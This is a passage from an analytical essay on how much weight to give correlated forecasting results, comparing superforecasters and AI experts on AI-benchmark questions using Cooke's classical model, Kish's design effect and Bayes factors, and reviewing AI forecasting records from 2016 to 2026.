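| 25 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The middle row is an illustration, but some real scores suggest a similar ratio. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve AI models on 334 Metaculus questions. The standard errors of their Brier scores were between 0.010 and 0.014, which implies noise of around 0.2 on each question. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.037, so the ratio is about (0.2/0.037)², or 29. Without the weakest model it would be nearly 70. Comparing forecasters on the same questions would lower the ratio by removing some of the noise, because hard questions worsen everyone's scores.

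With a ratio of 25, a reader who had expected no difference between superforecasters and experts would shrink the 0.24 gap on the AI tests to about 0.03. This is still a serious difference, equal to the expected penalty for being 18 points off on every question.

The right ratio also depends on how well the reader thinks superforecasters' long records on politics and economics predict their skill on AI. If those records are a good guide, little uncertainty about that skill remains, so τ is small and four AI questions should get little weight. A reader who doubts that forecasting skill carries over between subjects has reason to use a larger τ and to give the AI misses more weight as evidence about AI forecasts.

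### Cooke's ten test questions

Risk analysts often have to judge experts on short records. One common method is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke at Delft. It typically uses about ten test questions from the experts' field. The analyst picks questions whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For each question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

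These percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If pᵢ is the expected share in a bin and sᵢ the actual share, the analyst calculates 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) over N questions and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting p-value is the expert's calibration score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that makes the combined forecast perform best on the test questions.

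Suppose three experts each answer ten questions, and we count how many true answers fall in each of the four bins. An expert with counts of 0, 5, 4 and 1 gets a calibration score of 0.68, one with 1, 4, 3 and 2 gets 0.31, and one with 3, 2, 1 and 4 gets 0.0001. Ten questions are enough to expose the third expert's gross overconfidence, because seven of the ten true answers fell outside that expert's 90% ranges. They are much worse for separating the first two experts, because two unlucky answers can halve a good expert's score.

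Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the method. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them, but this was an easy test because it scored the forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights. They then set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting won in 26 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

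An earlier check was less favourable. Robert Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, left out one test question at a time and found that performance weighting did better in only nine of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combined forecast, which is then scored on that same question.

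The 26 wins also depend on how much one values narrow ranges. Colson and Cooke scored each method by multiplying calibration by information. Performance weighting produced forecasts about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but its calibration score was only about three-quarters as high on questions not used to set the weights. Someone who worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

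Four questions are too few for Cooke's method, as trying it on the AI tests shows. If FRI's percentages are the chances of a result at least as high, or a medal at least as early, the benchmark results fell between the 50th and 95th percentiles of both groups' forecasts. The calibration score would then be about 0.60 for the experts and 0.10 for the superforecasters. The scores differ only because of the International Mathematical Olympiad question, where the experts' 8.6% is above the 5% boundary and the superforecasters' 2.3% is below it. If the superforecasters had said 6%, the two groups would have had the same score.

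## What one shared surprise does to the evidence

If the four AI results had been independent, they would favour the domain experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But much the same technology produced all four results, and allowing for that probably lowers the ratio to between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1.

### Why the results moved together

Developers used large language models to make progress on competition mathematics, exam questions, long reading passages and Olympiad proofs, which a forecaster in 2022 could still treat as separate problems. They trained bigger models on more text with more computing power, which raised scores on almost every test. They also taught the models to reason at length before answering, which helped most with mathematics. A forecaster who didn't expect this was likely to forecast too low on all four tests. It was a common surprise, meaning one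 unexpected development that moves the outcomes of several questions in the same direction.

The experts also came closer on the cost of the largest AI experiment, but that wasn't a separate success. Larger training budgets are one reason scores rose, so a forecaster who expected companies to spend heavily also had reason to expect higher scores.

Across language models, scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, and found that a single weighted average of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews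 some earlier work that found a weaker connection, with one general factor explaining 65.6% of the variance, and mentions an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tests.

These figures show how scores on different tests correlate across models, but we need to know how a forecaster's errors on those tests would correlate across the ways AI could have developed after 2022. The two correlations can differ. If everyone had known in 2022 how capable the best model of 2024 would be overall, their remaining errors might have been nearly independent, no matter how closely scores correlate across models. But nobody knew that, and overall capability was probably the main thing they got wrong.

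Mathematics may also be partly separate. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that MATH scores correlated less with other benchmarks than most benchmarks' scores did. In the study of 77 models, the second most important pattern in the scores mainly reflected mathematics and coding. One could therefore argue that forecasters faced two surprises, one from larger models, which raised MMLU and QuALITY scores, and one from better reasoning, which raised MATH scores and led to the Olympiad medal.

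### How much four correlated questions are worth

People who run household surveys have the same problem. Interviewing 50 people in one village is cheaper than interviewing one person in each of 50 villages, but neighbours tend to resemble one another. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê give the example of access to a village clinic. Either everyone in the village has access or nobody does, so a second interview there adds no information about access.

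The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much information such a sample loses. Maurice Kendall gives a short derivation in the foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975). Applied to forecasting, it starts with n questions on which a forecaster's errors each have variance σ², and assumes that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so it equals nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

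variance of the average error = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent questions the variance would be σ²/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the average correlation between errors on different questions. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand questions about AI benchmarks provide less evidence than two independent questions.

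According to Kendall, ρ in surveys is usually between 0 and 0.2, but the clusters are large. If ρ is 0.1, fifty interviews in one village give as much information as 8.5 independent ones. The tournament had only four AI tests, but their ρ was probably much higher.

| ρ | Effective number of questions (n = 4) | Ceiling for any number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
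| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

This correlation makes the experts' lead less impressive. Their lead of 0.24 in Brier score was almost three standard deviations under MacKay's bound, but that bound assumes independent questions. If ρ is 0.8, we should divide by the square root of 1.18 instead of the square root of 4. The standard deviation could then be as large as 0.15, which would make the lead only about 1.6 standard deviations, short of the usual threshold of two. A reader who would have shrunk the gap to 0.03 should also shrink it further, to about 0.01.

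Correlation weakens the evidence this much because the experts forecast higher than the superforecasters on every test. If they had forecast higher on two tests and lower on the other two, a surprise that raised all the scores would have helped them on the first two and hurt them on the rest.

The tie across all 38 resolved questions also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a tournament has 40 questions, eight in each of five subjects. If ρ is 0.5 within a subject and zero between subjects, each subject provides as much evidence as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent questions, and the whole tournament as much as about nine. The real correlations could be much lower outside AI, but the 38 questions probably still provide less evidence than 38 independent ones would.

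### From 65 to 1 to about 3 to 1

The ratio of 65 to 1 comes from multiplying the experts' advantage on each test:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

This again treats FRI's percentages as yes-or-no forecasts. A reader who started with no preference between the two sets of forecasts would now be 98.5% confident in the experts' set.

Multiplying is correct only if each result would have been just as surprising to someone who already knew the others. To allow for correlation, we can multiply the natural logarithm of the uncorrected Bayes factor, ln 65 = 4.17, by n_eff/n, the effective number of questions divided by the actual number. If ρ is 0.5, that fraction is 0.4, which reduces the logarithm to 1.67 and the Bayes factor to e^1.67, or about 5.3.

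| ρ | n_eff/n | Corrected Bayes factor | Confidence in the experts' forecasts, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 14 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 74% |

If two independent surprises each completely determined the results of two tests, the effective number of questions would be two and the Bayes factor about 8. That seems too high to me as a best guess, because developers built the reasoning methods on top of the larger models. It is a reasonable upper estimate for someone who thinks mathematics was a separate surprise.

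The scaling has some theoretical support. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) covers how to combine several experts' probabilities for one event. If n experts are calibrated, and their log odds follow bell curves with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair, each expert's log odds should get a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Suppose an event starts at 50%, and one expert says 70% while another says 80%. The combined probability is 90% if the experts are independent, but only 76% if their correlation is 0.95. If we treat each AI test as an "expert" on which group's forecasts to believe, and its log ratio as that expert's log odds, the weight is exactly n_eff/n.

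It is still an approximation, because yes-or-no results don't follow bell curves. A bigger problem is that nobody has measured ρ, so its value is an assumption. It can't be estimated from the four results either, because each question resolved only once. Readers can choose a value from the table based on how much of AI progress they attribute to a single cause, but 3.4 is no more scientific than 5.3.

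### Two possible speeds of progress

We can also model the surprise directly. Suppose AI progress after 2022 could have been either fast or slow. If it was fast, each of the four outcomes had an 80% chance, and if it was slow, each had a 2% chance. Once the speed is fixed, the outcomes are independent. A forecaster who gives fast progress a probability of w should therefore give each outcome a probability of

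0.8w + 0.02(1 − w)

The superforecasters' average forecast was 9.7%, which makes w about 10%. The experts' average was 24.6%, which makes w about 29%. The probability of all four outcomes is 0.8⁴w + 0.02⁴(1 − w), or about 0.41w, because all four would almost never happen under slow progress. This probability is 4.0% for the superforecasters and 11.9% for the experts, so the Bayes factor is 2.9.

We can see where the 2.9 comes from by revealing the results one at a time and applying Bayes' rule to each. The order doesn't matter because the model gives every test the same probability.

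| Results already known | Superforecasters' chance of fast progress | Experts' chance of fast progress | Superforecasters' chance of the next result | Experts' chance of the next result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 29% | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |
| One | 81% | 94% | 65% | 75% | 1.15 |
| Two | 99.4% | 99.8% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 1.004 |
| Three | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 80% | 80% | 1.000 |

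The first result contributes a factor of 2.5, and the other three together contribute only 1.2. A superforecaster who reasoned this way would have become 81% confident of fast progress after the first result and then largely agreed with the experts about the rest. The later results look like further failures only because everyone had to forecast all four tests before seeing any of the results.

The model can also be used to check the scaling method. In the model, the correlation between outcomes is 0.62 under the superforecasters' beliefs and 0.68 under the experts'. Applying Kish's formula to the average ratio of 2.5 with a ρ of 0.65 gives a Bayes factor of about 3.5, somewhat above the model's exact value of 2.9.

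Changing the 80% hardly affects the Bayes factor, because it cancels out of the ratio. The 2% matters more. The factor would be 2.5 if the outcomes were impossible under slow progress, 4.2 if each had a 5% chance, and nearly 10 if each had an 8% chance. At 8%, slow progress would account for most of the superforecasters' 9.7%, so they would have given fast progress only a 2% chance. I think 8% is too high for slow progress, but someone who disagrees should give the record more weight.

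Using averages causes another problem. The model has the superforecasters giving all four outcomes together a 4% chance, although they gave the Olympiad medal alone only 2.3%. Nobody can consistently believe that. With different probabilities for each test, the model can match all eight of the original forecasts. For example, let the superforecasters give fast progress a 10% chance and the experts 37.5%, and use these probabilities for the outcomes:

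| Test | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49% | 5% |
| MMLU | 65% | 0.7% |
| QuALITY | 97% | 12% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 23% | 0.01% |

The chance of all four is now 0.7% for the superforecasters and 2.7% for the experts, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.75, a little higher than 2.9 but still far below 65.

### How badly the superforecasters did

The Bayes factors so far compare superforecasters with experts, who also forecast too low. To judge the superforecasters' absolute reliability on AI, we can compare them with an imaginary forecaster who gave fast progress a 50% chance. In the simple version of the model, that forecaster would have given the four results together a probability of 20.5%, about five times the superforecasters' 4.0%. The version that matches all eight forecasts also gives a factor of five.

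Someone who was certain of fast progress would have beaten the superforecasters by a factor of ten. More results of the same kind could not raise that factor, because the superforecasters gave fast progress a 10% chance and no rival could give it more than 100%. If progress had been slow and none of the four outcomes had happened, the superforecasters would have beaten the 50% forecaster by a factor of only 1.8.

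Bad luck therefore becomes a more plausible explanation. When we treated the four outcomes as independent, even the experts' probabilities implied only a one-in-500 chance that all four would happen. Under the simple two-speed model, the chance is about one in eight for the experts and one in 25 for the superforecasters. The version with separate probabilities gives lower chances, about one in 38 and one in 140, mainly because it keeps the low forecasts for the Olympiad. But in both versions the superforecasters' main mistake was to give a 10% chance to something that happened, which good forecasters should expect once in every ten such cases.

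Whether it was a mistake depends on what anyone could have known in 2022. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every event in a contest has the same probability, equally likely to be 25% or 75%. Before anyone knows which, the right forecast for each event is 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. If the probability turns out to be 75%, a rival who said 75% every time will average about 0.19 and almost certainly win a long contest, and a rival who always said 25% will do the same if it turns out to be 25%. The person with the right forecast therefore nearly always loses to one of these rivals, and adding more events doesn't help.

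Frongillo and colleagues treat 50% as the best forecast because they assume that nobody could have found out the true probability in advance. If someone could have, a forecast of 50% reflected a failure to do the research. The speed of AI progress was probably partly predictable. No one in 2022 could have been sure of it, but Google's Minerva had made a large gain on the MATH benchmark months before the forecasts closed. Given that result, a 10% chance of fast progress looks low even without hindsight, although 50% might have looked high.

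The same effect distorts rankings of individuals. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. If the system gives each candidate an even chance of winning the presidential election, its forecasts will be cautious and its score moderate. If it assumes one candidate will win, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score and a good chance of ranking first. Similarly, an overconfident bet on fast progress would have put an XPT participant near the top on the four AI tests.

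Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, and point out that the forecasts must also be made on different dates. This limits what the tournament's remaining questions can show. The forecasts for 2030 were also made in 2022, and someone who didn't expect rapid AI progress by 2024 probably didn't allow for it in their 2030 forecasts either, so many of the AI forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Forecasts made later, by people who had already seen ChatGPT, give a better chance of finding a new surprise.

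### The missing joint forecasts

The two-speed model adds information that nobody collected. Participants forecast each test separately, and FRI did not ask how likely they thought all four outcomes were together. Their separate forecasts are consistent with any chance of all four from zero up to the forecast for the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

The Bayes factor would be 3.7 if both groups believed in the strongest possible connection between the tests, and 65 if both believed the tests were independent. If instead the superforecasters thought the four outcomes would almost certainly occur together, while the experts thought they were independent, the superforecasters would have given the actual results a probability of 2.3% and the experts only 0.2%, so the evidence would favour the superforecasters by more than 11 to 1. That combination of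 beliefs is far-fetched, but the separate forecasts don't rule it out.

Averaging within a group makes the joint forecast even harder to recover. In the earlier example, four experts say 5% and one says 85%, for an average of 21%. Suppose each expert gives the same probability for all four tests and thinks the tests are independent. Multiplying the four averages puts the chance of all four outcomes at 0.2%. Calculating that chance for each expert and then averaging gives about 10%, nearly all of it from the optimist. Disagreement about the speed of progress thus has the same effect as correlation, even if no individual expert believes in a common cause.

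FRI has the individual answers, so it could do this calculation for the people who forecast all four tests, but it would still have to assume how closely each person thought the tests were connected. Asking for complete joint forecasts would be impractical because, as Frongillo and colleagues note, m yes-or-no questions have 2^m possible combinations of answers. That is 16 for four questions and about 275 billion for 38. A tournament could instead ask a few conditional questions, such as how likely an Olympiad medal would be if the record on MMLU passed 90% by 2024. Even one or two would show whether participants expected results on the tests to be correlated.

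A simpler remedy is to change the scoring. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that it might be better to give each group of closely connected events equal weight. Otherwise, asking the same question twice doubles its influence on the result. In the XPT, equal weighting would mean averaging the AI scores and counting the average once, alongside one score for nuclear weapons, one for carbon capture and so on. The organiser would still have to decide which questions belong in each group.

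### Many forecasters who think alike

Correlation between questions limits what we can learn about a forecaster. A separate problem is that forecasters are correlated with one another, which limits what we can learn about the world from their agreement. If 88 superforecasters say that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, they provide fewer than 88 independent pieces of evidence, because they have read many of the same arguments and learned similar methods.

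Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent experts such a group is worth. They imagined a decision-maker who combines estimates from k experts whose errors follow bell curves and all have the same correlation, r, with one another. They calculated how much uncertainty the decision-maker would have left, and then how many independent experts would leave the same amount. The answer has the same form as Kish's formula:

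equivalent number of independent experts = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

No number of experts is worth more than 1/r independent ones, a limit that Clemen and Winkler describe as "remarkably low" in many cases. If r is 0.2, even a million experts are worth no more than five independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, because each new one adds so little.

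*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical r of 0.1 to 0.3 for people forecasting the same questions. It also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models from different companies on 568 questions. By this formula, the three models were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

The next table applies the human range to the number of XPT participants behind the final medians for AI extinction. The formula is for averages, so it is only a rough guide to medians.

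| Correlation between forecasters (r) | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

There were three times as many superforecasters as experts, but this gives the superforecasters' median very little extra weight. Their real correlation may well have been higher, because participants spent months discussing the questions in teams. The experts disagreed more after those discussions, so r may have been lower for them, and their median could even deserve more weight despite the smaller group.

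The two kinds of correlation also combine. If all 88 superforecasters had answered all four AI questions, they would have produced 352 forecasts. Most of those would have been too low for the same reason, and many of the forecasters would have reached their view in similar ways, so it would be wrong to count 352 separate failures.

Correlated errors help, however, when we want to know which of two forecasters is better. The statistical appendix to *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that ranks AI forecasters, gives the example of one model that beats another by the same small amount on every question. Each model's average score may be very uncertain, because some questions are much harder than others. But the difference between their scores doesn't vary, so comparing them question by question will identify the better model.

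That test treats the questions as independent, which, according to the appendix, could make the results look more certain than they are. The benchmark draws on many subjects and sources, which gives it some protection against a single surprise. The four AI tests have much less, because a general improvement in language models could raise scores on all of them.

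## Whether other sets of AI forecasts add independent evidence

The AI questions in the 2022 tournament provide about as much information as one or two independent questions would. More benchmarks from the same years would add little, because the same progress in language models raised those scores too. Forecasts from another period add more, because people who have just seen AI beat their expectations can adjust. If they forecast too low again, it is harder to attribute both misses to one surprise.

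The reader from the earlier example gives a 25% chance to the hypothesis that superforecasters consistently underestimate AI. One bad miss, with a Bayes factor of 3, raises that probability to 50%. If misses from the same period have a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand of them provide only as much evidence as 1.25 independent misses, and the probability never exceeds 57%. Adding just one miss from a new period to the first, with a correlation of one third between the two, raises it to 63%.

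### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Levermore (2023) graded the answers six and a half years later and judged that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, compared with the ten that had happened.

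Levermore gave the researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Moving every date earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened it to at least 0.26, so the researchers had the overall pace about right. They were worse at predicting which milestones would come first, since giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.215. However, Levermore's method rounded probabilities down, which probably worsened their score slightly.

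In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same list in 2023 and agreed with Levermore on all but one milestone. By Alexander's count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. But Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than predicted at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. So although the early and late errors were equal in number, the researchers tended to expect too little of the abilities that language models soon acquired.

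Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 740 researchers, about 6% of whom had also answered in 2016. When Alexander graded the new answers in 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024.

Even so, the researchers did badly. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If forecasters are calibrated, that should happen to about three of 32 milestones at most. But the misses had few separate causes. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey began (it beat top poker players in 2019, for example), so the researchers were wrong about what AI could already do. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey ended, though the researchers' median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years. ChatGPT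 also came out a month after the XPT's forecasts closed. The survey therefore adds little independent evidence to the tournament's, even though it asked hundreds of different people about different tasks.

Alexander suspects that many researchers had no worked-out forecast and just chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. Someone who always answers "in about six years" will look accurate if AI happens to take six years, but will look badly wrong if asked again just before the breakthrough. If he is right, the good results of 2016 were partly luck.

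ChatGPT changed researchers' minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

### Paid forecasters before ChatGPT

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group put questions about four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over four yearly deadlines starting on 30 June 2022.

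| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far in the tails of the forecasts. Progress on the last benchmark, which measures robustness, was slower than forecasters expected.

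The forecasters had some excuses. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the miss on MATH much smaller. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, posted a personal forecast for MATH that made the result even more surprising than the group's forecast. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026, with no limits on the shape of the forecast. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be above 50% by then.

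The XPT participants had until the end of October 2022 to take this result into account, and seem to have learned something from it. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected a score just above 50% in 2025. A year later, the XPT's AI experts gave a median forecast of 80% for 2024, which was still too low, since the best score reached 94.8%. Among the early forecasts, these two come closest to a repeated miss on one benchmark, although mostly different people made them.

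A larger set of forecasts from about the same time shows no clear bias in either direction. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. If forecasts are unbiased, 30% of outcomes should fall below the forecasts' 30th percentile, 60% below the 60th, and so on. Prieto found no significant departure from this pattern. However, even if the 69 results were independent, the test would detect a bias only if it shifted one of those shares by more than about 16 percentage points, and the results were probably not independent.

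Errors in opposite directions again balanced out overall. Metaculus forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing hardware and the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these questions were about AI progress. One measure of hardware covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Without such questions, underestimates of benchmark progress would make up more of the record. But Prieto also found no bias in an earlier set of 34 questions that top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered.

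AI seemed harder to predict than other subjects. Forecasts in the tournament had an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of the same type on the site. A score of zero is no better than spreading probability evenly over the whole range. Alexander cites a similar result for yes-or-no questions, on which Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points for AI and 1.25 for all subjects. Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about AI. Forecasters can also find a subject difficult without leaning in either direction.

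### A group that came close in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people, who were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

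| Benchmark | Task | Starting record | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

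The respondents underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points and on OSWorld by 13, overestimated them on SWE-Bench Verified, and were almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the record from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures a few weeks after its release, so some respondents started from the higher number.

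The survey's respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

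These results count against the idea that AI always progresses faster than forecasters expect. A group that followed the field closely made good predictions of most benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI also found that the respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so a belief in short timelines doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

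The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a new survey in 2025, which gives superforecasters a second test after the XPT. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes the survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), as a three-year study of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's approximately 60 superforecasters answer new questions roughly every month.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by LEAP and others with results up to October 2026. The table combines Todd's figures with FRI's.

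| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's forecast, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro record, 2026 | 14% (experts) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
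| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

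Todd, a member of the panel, chose which forecasts to discuss, so this is not a full scoring of LEAP. Most of the deadlines had not passed when Todd wrote, so, as with the tournament's questions for 2030, only forecasts that were too low could already be proved wrong. That is little excuse for the FrontierMath forecasts, which were about 60 points too low three months before the deadline. It matters more for questions where the result is still close to the forecast.

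One of these questions uses a measure from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When FRI asked about it in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and a new model doubled it before the survey closed. Within three weeks, the record had nearly reached the median forecasts for the end of the year.

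The evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of very hard programming problems, is weaker than the percentages suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports in a note that the set in use had only 15 problems. The four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was therefore equivalent to about two problems. Just after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, a score that the median expert had expected only by the end of 2030. Todd's later figure of 53% would be eight problems.

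The AI Digest's readers and the panel can be compared directly on FrontierMath. The readers predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Months later, with more recent information, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel went lower still. An unforeseeable event can't fully explain why the panel underestimated progress on the benchmark so badly.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too low. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also saw a rise from 10% to 12% as continuing the pace of a rise from 2% to 4%, when steady progress at that stage means doubling again, to 20%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

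Almost everyone missed the progress in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a steady chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

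The forecasts about GDP and jobs held up, but they were an easy test. Large economies rarely change much in 18 months, and even Todd, who expected fast progress in AI, thought most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. Because both cautious and bold forecasters expected no large effect so soon, the result is only weak evidence about which of them to trust, as humanity's survival to 2100 would be.

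### How many surprises there were

| Forecasts made | Forecasters | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Balanced overall, too low on writing and coding |
| From 2019 | Metaculus users | Balanced overall, too low on benchmarks |
| 2021 | Professionals on Hypermind | Much too low on mathematics and exams, too high on robustness |
| 2022 | AI researchers, XPT participants | Much too low on language and mathematics |
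| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest readers | Close on most benchmarks, too low on revenue |
| 2025–26 | LEAP panel | Much too low on mathematics and coding, too low on revenue, right so far on GDP and jobs |

The hundreds of questions in the table cover perhaps three surprises about what AI can do. The first was the jump in language models' abilities in 2021 and 2022, which explains the Hypermind results and probably many of the low forecasts on Metaculus and in the 2016 survey. The second was the progress between late 2022 and 2025 that the XPT participants missed. The third is the speed of progress in mathematics and coding since mid-2025. These surprises aren't fully independent, because all three involved developers improving the same kind of model.

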